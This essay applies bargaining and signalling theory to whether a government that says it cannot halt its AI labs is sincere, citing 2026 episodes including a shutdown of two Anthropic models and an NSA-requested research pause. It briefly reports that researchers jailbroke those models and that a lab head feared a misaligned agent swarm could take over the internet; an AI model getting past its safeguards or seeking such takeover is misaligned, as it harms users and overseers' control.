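# How a rival can tell whether a government really cannot halt its AI labs

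## What a government means when it says it cannot stop its AI labs

The leading frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are American and Chinese, and most are private businesses. A government that fears what a rival's labs are building may demand a halt, meaning a state order that ends the training of new frontier models rather than one that only blocks their release or sale. The rival may answer that it would stop the labs if it could, but that they are private and it has no power to do so. This may be true, or it may be an excuse for letting the labs continue. The government that made the demand has to judge from outside, using laws, court cases, data centres and budgets, because the people who know the truth may have reasons not to tell it.

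Calls for restraint grew loud in September 2026, and some of the loudest came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, head of the American lab Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was not asking for a halt, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also wanted safety measures to catch up, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Governments were vaguer. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining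 it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how that will work. Leaders can make such statements whether or not they mean to restrain the labs, so students of signalling look for acts whose consequences an insincere government would not accept.

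As of early December 2026, no government seems to have formally claimed that it cannot stop its AI labs. The two that matter most, the United States and China, have instead openly refused to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop, and that the government has enough tools for such problems and has used them before, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *白宫反问AI公司*, 2026). The same month, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and added, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). His "can't" expresses a view of what would be wise, so an observer should not count it as a claim of inability. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer,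 *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

Even so, a government could foreseeably claim that it cannot stop its labs. It needs no such excuse while it can refuse to stop them without consequence. But if an accident, an ally or its own voters made open refusal damaging, "we would, but we cannot" would be an obvious reply. If the American government said this, Kratsios's earlier remark would be evidence against it.

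### Willing or unwilling, able or unable

Whether a government wants a halt and whether it could bring one about are separate questions, and together they give four cases.

| | Able to halt its labs | Unable to halt its labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | Frontier training stops, perhaps after some weeks of drafting and enforcement. | *Genuine inability.* Real efforts fail for reasons outside the government's control: the legislature votes a bill down, a court strikes out an order, a lab moves its work abroad. |
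| **Unwilling** | Open refusal or, if the government says that it cannot act, *feigned inability.* Little effort, or effort that stops short of working: a ban with no inspectors, a fine that a lab can easily afford. | Little effort, and none that would have worked. The plea is true, but it is not the reason for the inaction. |

Most of the difficulty is in telling a government that wants to halt its labs but cannot from one that is pretending to be in that position. Both can point to a bill that died or an order that changed nothing. The difference is why the effort failed, and a government that wants its own effort to fail can partly control how the failure looks.

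It is easy to forget that a government may be both unwilling and unable to halt its labs. Such a government may not know its own limits because it has never tested them. Proof that no statute allows a halt would place a government in the right-hand column of the table, but it would not determine the row, because a government that lacks the power might not use it even if it had it.

### Legal, practical and political inability

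"Cannot" covers several different obstacles, and a government that pleads inability should be able to say which one it faces.

Legal inability means that no law in force lets the government order a halt, or that the courts would overturn the order. The United States could make a respectable case that it is in this position. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, judged that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing statutes on defence production, export control and economic emergencies might achieve some of its goals. Writers for Lawfare, an American site on national-security law, were unsure whether the president could require even a vetting process for new models. Another Lawfare analysis described the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era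 statute that lets the president direct private industry, as an awkward fit for disputes over AI safeguards, because Congress wrote it with steel mills and tank factories in mind.

However, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) complained that the government's power to sanction AI companies faces few clear limits. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority "plausible" for the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models. Neither point shows that a president could lawfully end training, but they make it hard to accept an administration's claim that it legally cannot stop its labs if it has not tried. Legal gaps are also the easiest obstacle for an outsider to check, since statutes are public. A government with a working majority can close them, so they explain a delay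 better than years of inaction.

A government is practically unable to stop its labs when it has the authority but lacks the means. It may not know where training is happening, or may be unable to tell training from inference, the running of finished models for users. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes such a loss of visibility, in which regulators learn of a major training run too late or cannot evaluate it independently. Singer, in the exchange with Leicht, called the science of verifying what labs do "nascent". Still, it is hard to believe that a capable state could not find its largest labs, because frontier training needs specialised chips and data centres in quantities that are difficult to hide from the authorities who connect the electricity. A claim of practical inability is more convincing when it concerns smaller developers or work that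 has moved to another country.

Political inability is the hardest kind to pin down. The law and the means to stop the labs exist, or could exist, but the leader lacks the votes or would lose office by trying. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described the US Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, and Leicht thought it unlikely to act in time. The labs have also become hard to separate from the rest of the economy. The Cairo Review essay lists their cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals among the reasons Washington would avoid a direct takeover. According to the same essay, Beijing has far more coercive power over its companies, but a lab could fall behind if heavy-handed control drove away its best researchers.

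A government that could halt its AI labs but won't accept the consequences is unwilling, not unable. One workable test is to imagine a leader who put a halt above everything else, including re-election. The government is truly unable only if that leader would still fail. If that leader would succeed, even if the halt did serious harm, then the present leader is unwilling, perhaps for good reasons. The answer also depends on who counts as "the government". When a president wants a halt and the legislature blocks it, the president is unable but the state as a whole is unwilling, so a rival that wants to change the outcome has to consider the legislature.

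### Involuntary defection and the uses of weakness

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game at two tables, where a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one and must win consent at home at the other. His "win-set" is the set of deals that domestic constituents would accept. Consent need not involve a vote. If a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but its labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, as it would if parliament rejected the deal. Labs that evaded a halt would play the same role as those unions.

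Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, which is breaking a promise out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator means to keep the promise but cannot get it approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress would not ratify the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan likewise could not keep a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon. A government that says it cannot stop its AI labs is claiming the same inability, but before it has promised anything. Putnam noted that a strategic negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as involuntary, and that outsiders might find it difficult to tell the difference. Concern for reputation presumably limits this deception, though Putnam left open how far a state's reputation carries over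 to its negotiators.

A government may pretend that it cannot stop its labs because appearing weak can bring benefits. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive assistance that others would refuse to a stronger one. He added that threats do not deter a party too weak to enforce its will on those it represents. A government that says it cannot stop its labs can therefore hope to receive help and escape punishment while the labs keep training. Putnam argued that the smaller a negotiator's win-set (the range of agreements that could win approval at home) seems to be, the less the other side can extract, so each negotiator has an incentive to understate it. He quotes a British diplomat who called lamenting one's domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

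Inability and unwillingness are harder to tell apart when a government deliberately gives up its power to act. Schelling argues that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a bargainer who wants others to believe in a limit does best to make the limit real. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A government could do the same by sponsoring a law that strips it of authority over AI companies, then truthfully report that it has none. That inability is real, but the government chose it, so an observer should count it as unwillingness. Schelling also noticed that the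 device fails if the third party agrees to release the buyer from the bet. An observer should therefore find out who created any legal or contractual obstacle and who could remove it.

A government's claim that it cannot stop its AI labs is more believable from some countries than from others. Putnam thought that diplomats of an entrenched dictatorship are less able than those of a democracy to claim credibly that domestic pressure limits what they can agree to. The American separation of powers makes involuntary defection, in which a government cannot deliver what it promised because of domestic opposition, more likely and foreign partners warier. By that reasoning, a rival should believe the claim more readily from Washington than from Beijing. But Putnam also gives reasons to distrust quick judgments about another country's politics. Negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually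 wrong about one another's domestic situation, and an earlier study of crises by Snyder and Diesing found that decision-makers rarely attempted such assessments and did badly when they tried.

Bonn also offers an example of a credible plea of weakness. President Carter persuaded the German chancellor that freeing American oil prices at once was politically impossible, but that doing it by 1981 was feasible. He sent a senior senator to Bonn beforehand to help make the case, and he later kept the promise. Because Carter said specifically what he could do as well as what he couldn't, the other side had something to hold him to. A government that lists only what it cannot do about its labs gives a rival much less to hold it to.

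### What turns on the judgment

If a government really cannot halt its labs, threats are mostly wasted, because it already wants what its rival wants. The rival does better to be patient or to offer help that fits the obstacle, such as time for a statute to pass, technical assistance with monitoring, or a concession that the leader can show to doubters at home. Putnam describes something similar in the IMF's negotiations with Italy in 1977. The IMF's first demands for austerity provoked the unions and the left-wing parties, so its negotiator consulted them directly and changed the proposal to prevent an involuntary defection. If the government is only pretending to be unable, such help rewards stalling, and the rival has to make continued training worse for the government than a halt. A government that is both unwilling and unable needs pressure before it will use any help.

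Misjudging whether a government can stop its labs does harm either way. Pressure on a government that is willing but weak can discredit the people who were trying to stop the labs. If the government is only pretending to be unable, patience gives the labs more time, and time may be short. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

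The danger is the same whether a government cannot stop its labs or chooses not to, because a model trained against the government's wishes is as capable as one trained with its approval. Putnam held that involuntary defection can be "just as fatal" to cooperation as the voluntary kind. Leicht made a similar point about companies, saying that almost as much risk remains if one major developer stays outside an agreement to slow down. A rival that correctly concludes that the other government is sincere should treat it more gently, but has no less reason to prepare its own defences.

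## What makes a signal hard to fake

A government can prove that it is able to halt its AI labs by halting one. It cannot prove inability the same way, because a government that was able to halt a lab could fake a failed attempt. Outsiders therefore have to judge how hard the government was trying.

Inability is also harder to establish than ability, because one working method is enough to show that a government can halt its labs, whereas inability means that every method would fail, including those nobody has tried. If a court strikes down an order based on one statute, an observer learns that this statute does not cover the labs. The observer learns much less about other statutes, what the legislature might pass, or the informal pressure officials can put on companies that need permits and contracts. Evidence of inability therefore builds up slowly, as several serious attempts fail.

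A government that can halt its AI labs can fake a failed attempt, for instance by arguing a weak case in court. Faking an attempt with a good chance of success is harder, because a government that brings a strong case against a lab for show may win, even though it wants its labs to keep training.

### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note or the announcement of a task force on AI. An index carries evidence in itself, because observers believe it is "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote this definition in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Snyder,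 in *Robert Jervis*, explains that indices are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. The independence of a country's courts and the electricity its data centres draw are both indices.

Snyder equates Jervis's distinction with the one scholars now draw between "cheap talk" and "costly signals", so an act that Jervis might have called an index is often called a signal today. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) explains that cheap talk is poor evidence because it requires no sacrifice, so actors with bad intentions can engage in it as easily as those with good ones. An action counts as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover, or if it severely limits the state's later choices.

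Even an index depends on the observer's theory of how things work. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that leaders start wars to distract their citizens will treat social unrest in a rival country as an index of aggression, while a colleague who doubts the theory will ignore it. Analysts of AI labs could disagree in the same way. One who thinks that frontier training needs a few enormous sites will read a fall in those sites' power use as an index of a halt, but one who thinks that a lab can spread the work over many smaller sites will not. A government that knows which measure its rival watches can also manipulate it, a problem that Snyder notes Jervis himself examined.

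A government's willingness to halt its labs and its inability to do so require different kinds of evidence. Acts that require a sacrifice are mainly evidence about willingness. To judge inability, an observer has to look at facts that the government did not arrange to support its claim, such as the constitution, the independence of the judges and the number of officials who understand how labs train models. A serious but failed attempt to halt the labs is evidence about both, so such attempts deserve close attention.

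### When a costly act separates the sincere from the insincere

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) shows how a difficult act can carry information even if it is useless in itself. In the model, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Education does not raise productivity, but it is harder for less productive people to acquire. If the difference is large enough, only productive people find a qualification worth having, so employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) adapts the idea to states that want their rivals to believe their threats.

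A separating signal is one that a sincere government will send and an insincere one will not. An act must meet two conditions to be such a signal. It must cost the sincere government less than that government gains if its rival believes it, and it must cost the feigner more than the feigner gains if its rival believes it. With C for the cost of the act and B for the benefit of belief:

C(sincere) < B(sincere) and C(feigner) > B(feigner)

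As an invented example, suppose that a sincere government and a feigner each gain 10 if their rival believes they cannot stop their labs. The sincere government would lose 4 by prosecuting a leading lab, and the feigner would lose 15. Prosecuting therefore leaves the sincere government 6 ahead and the feigner 5 behind, so only the sincere government does it. Now suppose that the sincere government would lose 1, and the feigner 2, by passing a law that lets the country's leader waive its requirements for any lab. Both would still come out ahead, by 9 and 8, so both pass it, and an observer who sees the law pass has no reason to change their mind.

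| Act | Cost to the sincere government | Cost to the feigner | Feigner's gain if its rival believes it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute a leading lab | 4 | 15 | 10 | Only the sincere government |
| Pass a law with a waiver | 1 | 2 | 10 | Both |
| Prosecute a leading lab when more is at stake | 4 | 15 | 40 | Both |

A painful act is not evidence that a government cannot halt its labs if a government that was only pretending would do the same. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either government, and a measure would do 9 worth of harm to each. The measure would look like a real sacrifice, but both would take it. An observer should therefore ask how much more an act would hurt a government that was pretending.

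Prosecuting a lab hurts a government that is only pretending it cannot halt its labs more than it hurts a sincere one, because the pretender does not want to win. Suppose the case brings either government 4 units of legal expense and political trouble. The sincere government loses nothing more, since it would be glad to see the lab lose. If losing the lab would set the pretender back 22 units, an even chance of winning the case adds an expected loss of 11, for a total of 15. That is more than the 10 units it would gain from being believed, so it would not prosecute. But it could bring a weaker case with a one in ten chance of success. The risk would then add only 2.2, for a total of 6.2, so the pretender would go to court, probably lose, and gain the 10. With these numbers, a prosecution separates the two governments only if its chance of success is above about 27 per cent. A rival therefore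 learns more from how strong the case looked when the government brought it than from the fact that the government lost.

Now suppose the feigner gains 40 if its rival believes it, perhaps because it expects the models in training to give it a lasting lead. If it still loses 15 by prosecuting, it comes out 25 ahead, so it prosecutes. The sincere government does too, and the observer can no longer tell them apart, although nothing about the court case has changed. To tell them apart again, the observer would need to find an act that makes the feigner lose more than 40 and the sincere government less than 10, and there may be few such acts.

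In practice, an observer will seldom know how much a government would gain by feigning. Suppose the observer thinks gains of 10 and 40 are equally likely. Every sincere government would prosecute, but only half of feigners would, so a prosecution is twice as likely from a sincere government as from a feigning one. This likelihood ratio of two is helpful but far from decisive.

In Spence's model, productive applicants can always signal their ability by enrolling on a course. But the weakness that prevents a government from halting its labs may also prevent it from signalling that it wants to. If no statute makes frontier training an offence, even a sincere government cannot prosecute labs for it, so a rival cannot infer what the government wants from the absence of prosecutions. The rival should look first at what a weak government can still do, such as publish the legal advice it received,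 use its votes in the legislature to back a bill, or let foreign experts examine what its regulators can and cannot see. The rival can also make an offer that only a sincere government would accept, which economists call screening.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

Fearon distinguished two mechanisms, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by arranging to be punished later for failing to follow through, typically by voters or other domestic audiences. A leader sinks costs by taking an expensive step at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either mechanism, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make credible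 threats to defend distant interests.

Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender later does. Every combination is possible, so there are four mechanisms. The examples here concern a government that wants to show it would halt its labs.

| | The price is the same whatever the government does later | The price depends on what the government does later |
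|---|---|---|
| **The government pays now** | *Sunk cost:* it builds and equips a national inspectorate for data centres. | *Reducible cost:* it buys out the labs' long-term contracts for chips and electricity, so that a halt will be cheaper when it comes. |
| **The government pays later** | *Installment cost:* it commits itself to funding independent monitors in every large data centre for ten years. | *Tying hands:* the leader promises voters that frontier training will end by a fixed date, and expects to lose office if it does not. |

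Pure examples of sunk costs are rare, as Fearon conceded. Mobilising an army uses up money, but it also improves the army's chance of winning, which changes what the government will want to do next. The government likewise cannot recover the cost of building the inspectorate, but the inspectors make a later halt easier to enforce and may embarrass a government that ignores their findings. An observer should separate these effects, because a government faking its inability to halt the labs might willingly pay for the inspectorate and then make sure that the inspectors find nothing.

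Quek's example of installment costs is an American nuclear base in an ally's country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must also keep guarding and staffing it, which Quek estimates at perhaps $260 million a year. A government may stop paying installments, and Quek notes that such a commitment may need support from another mechanism, such as a penalty for stopping. Without one, an observer should give more credit to a third year of funding actually provided for monitors than to a promise to fund them for ten years.

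Reducible costs help explain why rivals in a crisis often take seriously signals that are neither very expensive nor of much military use, a puzzle that Jervis raised. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the report reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Both steps would reduce American losses in a war without making victory more likely, and so made Kennedy's threat to fight easier to believe. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low.

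A government can prepare for a halt by buying out its labs' contracts. The money does it some good if training stops and is wasted if training continues, so a government that is only pretending it cannot halt its labs has less reason to spend it than a sincere one. The sincere government may still lose the money if its efforts to stop training fail.

Tying hands has a more serious drawback here. A leader who threatens war usually has an army that can fight one, but a leader who promises to end frontier training by June and truly lacks the power to do so will break the promise despite having meant it. A leader who only pretends to lack that power will break the same promise on purpose. Voters would punish both, so the rival would learn little by watching. The government does better to promise steps it controls, such as introducing a bill by March, appealing every court defeat, and publishing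 what its inspectors report. President Carter's promise at Bonn was believable partly because he limited it to what he could deliver.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. It counts licensing rules and investment in test facilities as sunk costs, long-term verification and tools that account for AI chips in data centres as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The list is a useful catalogue of what governments and companies might do, but CSET was writing about intentions in AI generally, and a government that only pretends to want a halt could do much of what is listed. It could license every lab that applied, and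 research into interpretable models would help its labs as well as reassure its rival.

Accounting for chips is the most promising signal for judging a claim of inability. A government that lets outsiders see where the chips are and what they are being used for gives up some of its freedom to hide training, which only a government faking inability would value. The accounts would also help show whether the government could find its labs' compute if it wanted to.

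CSET suggests that commitments in AI are more credible when public officials and company leaders send compatible messages. The reverse may hold when a government claims it cannot stop its labs. If it is really fighting them, the labs should be complaining, hiring lawyers and lobbying against it. Warm agreement between ministers and executives that nothing can be done would be a reason to doubt the claim. However, CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may weigh the costs of a signal differently from governments, so a lab that appears to defy the state may only be reassuring its investors.

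### When the prize is very large

The example in which the feigner gained 40 is close to a problem that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses in more detail. In that problem, the United States may be about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Its rivals fear that this would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way by every instrument of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and they might attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They stress that the advantage may turn out to be technically impossible, but rivals could act on the fear of it.

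Their subject is restraint in using powerful AI, which differs from inability to halt the labs that build it. In their analysis, the American government could do harm and promises not to, whereas a government that says it cannot halt its labs claims that it would if it could. Much of their reasoning about costs still applies, because in both cases an insincere government wants its rival to hold back while AI development continues.

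In their analysis, sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would bear a cost to look restrained, because both would want to avoid a preventive attack. The aggressive one has more to gain, because if it escapes attack it can go on to dominate its rivals. The cost is the same whatever happens later, so bearing it doesn't change what the government will want to do once it has the advantage. An aggressive government will therefore always bear the same cost as a restrained one and wait. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

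This conclusion also applies to a feigner that expects its labs to deliver something close to a decisive advantage. However much it spends on inspectorates and test facilities, its rival should assume that it would spend the same amount whether or not it was sincere. Many governments, though, have smaller reasons for protecting their labs, such as jobs, tax revenue or the goodwill of rich donors. A sunk cost can still distinguish feigners with these motives from sincere governments if it exceeds what the feigners hope to gain.

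One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a signal has to be convincing about a future in which AI has changed the sender's power and wealth. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a government that no longer needs other states will care less about their anger. Patell and Guest doubt that the threat of ordinary reputational damage would make a signal convincing, partly because American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seems to benefit.

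The invented prosecution suggests a partial answer, which is that an observer should prefer signals that put AI progress itself at risk, because the feigner's expected loss from them rises with its gain. When that gain rose from 10 to 40, the expected loss from prosecuting stayed at 15, as it would if it consisted of money and embarrassment. But 11 of the 15 units came from an even chance of losing the lab. If AI development has become four times as valuable to the feigner, the lab should be worth roughly four times as much, or 88 instead of 22. An even chance of losing it would then account for 44 units, bringing the total expected loss to 48, which is again more than the gain. The calculation fails if other labs could quickly take over the staff and chips of the one in court, since the feigner would then have little to lose.

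The type shift problem is that what a government wants can change. Formal models of signalling usually treat a state's character as fixed, but leaders leave office, and those who stay can change their minds. Patell and Guest think that rivals may expect American preferences to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Similarly, a leader who pleads inability, and who sincerely wanted a halt while the country's labs were behind, may want it less when they are about to win. An accident could also make a government that was feigning inability really want to stop. Evidence of sincerity therefore becomes less reliable with age, and a rival should give more weight to a sacrifice made last month than to one made last year.

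Patell and Guest's strongest remedy does not apply to a government that claims it cannot stop its labs. They describe foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, such as building AI systems that cannot or will not help with such an attack. Rivals who could verify the guarantee would have nothing to fear from the systems it covered. A government that gave up its legal authority over its labs would lose the means of reducing the danger, even though the move might resemble a guarantee. Schelling's house buyer shows why a bargainer might give up such power on purpose. The equivalent of a foreclosure guarantee would be to make frontier training impossible, which would amount to a halt.

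Patell and Guest regard escrow as more promising than most costly signals. A government would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. One option they suggest is to house AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them, while the United States kept using them remotely. But if a government that says it cannot halt its labs sent their chips abroad, it would show that it can take chips away from them, which would undermine its claim. It could more consistently deposit something of its own, such as a public supercomputer or part of its reserves. The terms would also have to make the loss of the deposit depend on the government's efforts to stop its labs. Otherwise, a government that sincerely tried and failed would lose its deposit, just like one that faked inability and never tried.

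Patell and Guest also consider the objection that American companies, not the American government, are developing powerful AI. They reply that the government may buy what the companies make, and that rivals may see closer ties than exist. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. So when a government says it cannot control its labs, its rival may never have seen them as separate from the state.

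## Checking what the government has already shown it can do

When a government says it cannot halt its AI labs, a rival should first look at the times that government stopped a powerful company from doing something profitable, and the times it tried and failed. Officials who shut a company down five years ago were not thinking about how a foreign government worried about frontier training would later interpret the case, so in Jervis's terms a past crackdown is closer to an index than to a signal. Most of the record is also public, so an analyst can study it before anyone has negotiated or spied on a data centre.

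### Why strength makes the excuse harder to believe

A reputation for strength can count against a negotiating partner, as the political scientists Kydd and Walter (2002) argued about peace talks in *Sabotaging the Peace*. They asked why extremists can wreck some peace processes and not others. Using a game-theoretic model, they argued that extremist violence is strategic and exploits uncertainty between the more moderate groups trying to make peace.

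1. A government and a moderate opposition group agree on a settlement, which the government must carry out in stages, for example by handing over territory. The government does not know whether the moderates mean to keep the peace or plan to take the territory and go on fighting.
2. Extremists who want the settlement to fail prepare attacks. The moderates choose how hard to work at stopping them.
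3. The government sees whether an attack takes place, but not how hard the moderates tried to prevent it.
4. The government revises its opinion of the moderates, and either carries on with the settlement or abandons it.

An attack destroys more of the government's trust in the moderates when they seemed strong enough to prevent it, because the most likely explanation is then that they let it happen. If they seemed too weak, the attack would probably have happened anyway, so the government learns little about what they want. In the 1990s, Israelis had to judge whether Yasser Arafat was unable or unwilling to stop Hamas's bombings.

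A government that says it cannot halt its AI labs is in the position of the moderates, and its rival has to decide whether to keep trusting it. Continued frontier training takes the place of the attack. The analogy is imperfect because a rival may not notice a training run, whereas a bombing is public. Labs also train for their own reasons rather than to spoil a negotiation, although a lab that opposed a halt would benefit if the rival lost trust and the talks collapsed.

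An invented example shows how much the rival's conclusion depends on the government's record. Suppose the rival initially thinks the government is as likely to want a halt as not. If the government is willing and able, training still has a 10 per cent chance of continuing over the next six months. If it is willing but unable, the chance is 90 per cent, and if it is unwilling, training certainly continues. Six months later, training has continued. The table shows what the rival should now believe, given how likely it initially thought the government was to be able to halt training, and assuming that ability and willingness are unrelated.

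| What explains the continued training | Record suggested a 90% chance that the government was able | Record suggested a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine inability | 8% | 38% |
| Feigned inability | 76% | 18% |
| Unwilling, and unable as well | 8% | 42% |
| Willing and able, but not yet successful | 8% | 2% |

After the rival has watched the same events, feigned inability is ten times as likely as genuine inability if the government has the strong record, but only about half as likely if it has the weak one. A government that expects to claim inability one day therefore has a reason to use its powers quietly or not at all, so an analyst should look hard for powers it has used without announcing them.

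### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already made a frontier lab shut down its best models, and it took about a day to decide to do so. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what happened. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that is, to get past their safeguards against misuse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Bessent at the Treasury. On the afternoon of Friday June 12, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, and announced the same day that it was doing so. It restored public access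 to Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days.

The government never published the order. Its likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

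Lawyers doubted that the act reached so far. The government also relied on its "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But when a foreigner types a question to a model running on American servers, the software never leaves the country, as noted in a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites. On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded any statute that could conceivably support it. By then the models had been off for eleven days, and Fable 5 was back a week later.

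Legal doubt did not delay the shutdown. A government with a debatable statute can stop a lab first and argue about it afterwards, and a company that defies an export order takes a serious risk, since wilful violations of the 2018 act carry up to 20 years in prison. So if an American administration said that it could not halt training because its lawyers expected to lose, a rival could fairly ask why that had not mattered in June. The administration could reasonably answer that a halt has to last. An order that would not survive in court may hold for three weeks, but a pause that short would achieve very little. The United States could be legally unable to impose a permanent halt but still able to impose a short one while Congress considered a law.

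The June order controlled who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. It is evidence that the government can restrict release quickly. It is only indirect evidence about training, but still useful because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. If the Commerce Department required licences for foreigners to work on models still in training, the labs would immediately lose many of their researchers. That would slow them badly, though a lab with enough American staff could carry on.

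The order also applied to only one company. Anthropic's competitors had no reason to resist a measure that sent them its customers, whereas a halt would give every lab the same reason to fight, and together they would have the money to do it. Anthropic also complied, so the order did not test the government's power to enforce it. A company may well accept an order it hopes will be lifted within weeks, but go to court or move abroad over one that would end its main business. Anthropic was already out of favour with the administration, too, so acting against it carried little political risk.

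Even with those limits, the case undermines any future claim by Washington that it cannot halt its labs. Just Security noted that the order departed sharply from the administration's vocal "hands off" approach to restricting American models. The government had promised for more than a year not to burden AI companies, yet it shut down two leading models within about a day of hearing of a problem. Its general statements about regulation were a poor guide to what it could do once it was alarmed. Kratsios's claim in September that the government had the tools it needed, and had used them before, seems fair.

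### Requests and unpublished rules

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, seems to have intervened further in the labs' work without issuing an order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked them to pause that research.

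Accounts of what followed differ. The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. Two days later, the companies neither announced nor denied a pause in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were tightening the safeguards on their models. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. An analyst who read only that statement might have concluded that the labs had refused the NSA's request. Two anonymous sources then told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic as early as October and Google in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei wrote that same weekend that it was unclear whether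 all of them had paused.

If the Reuters sources are right, this episode is closer to a halt than the June shutdown was. The government got three companies to stop research inside their labs at the same time by asking them to. One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months, and researchers there and elsewhere were frustrated. A rival who surveyed only the president's statutory powers would have missed this, since no statute was involved.

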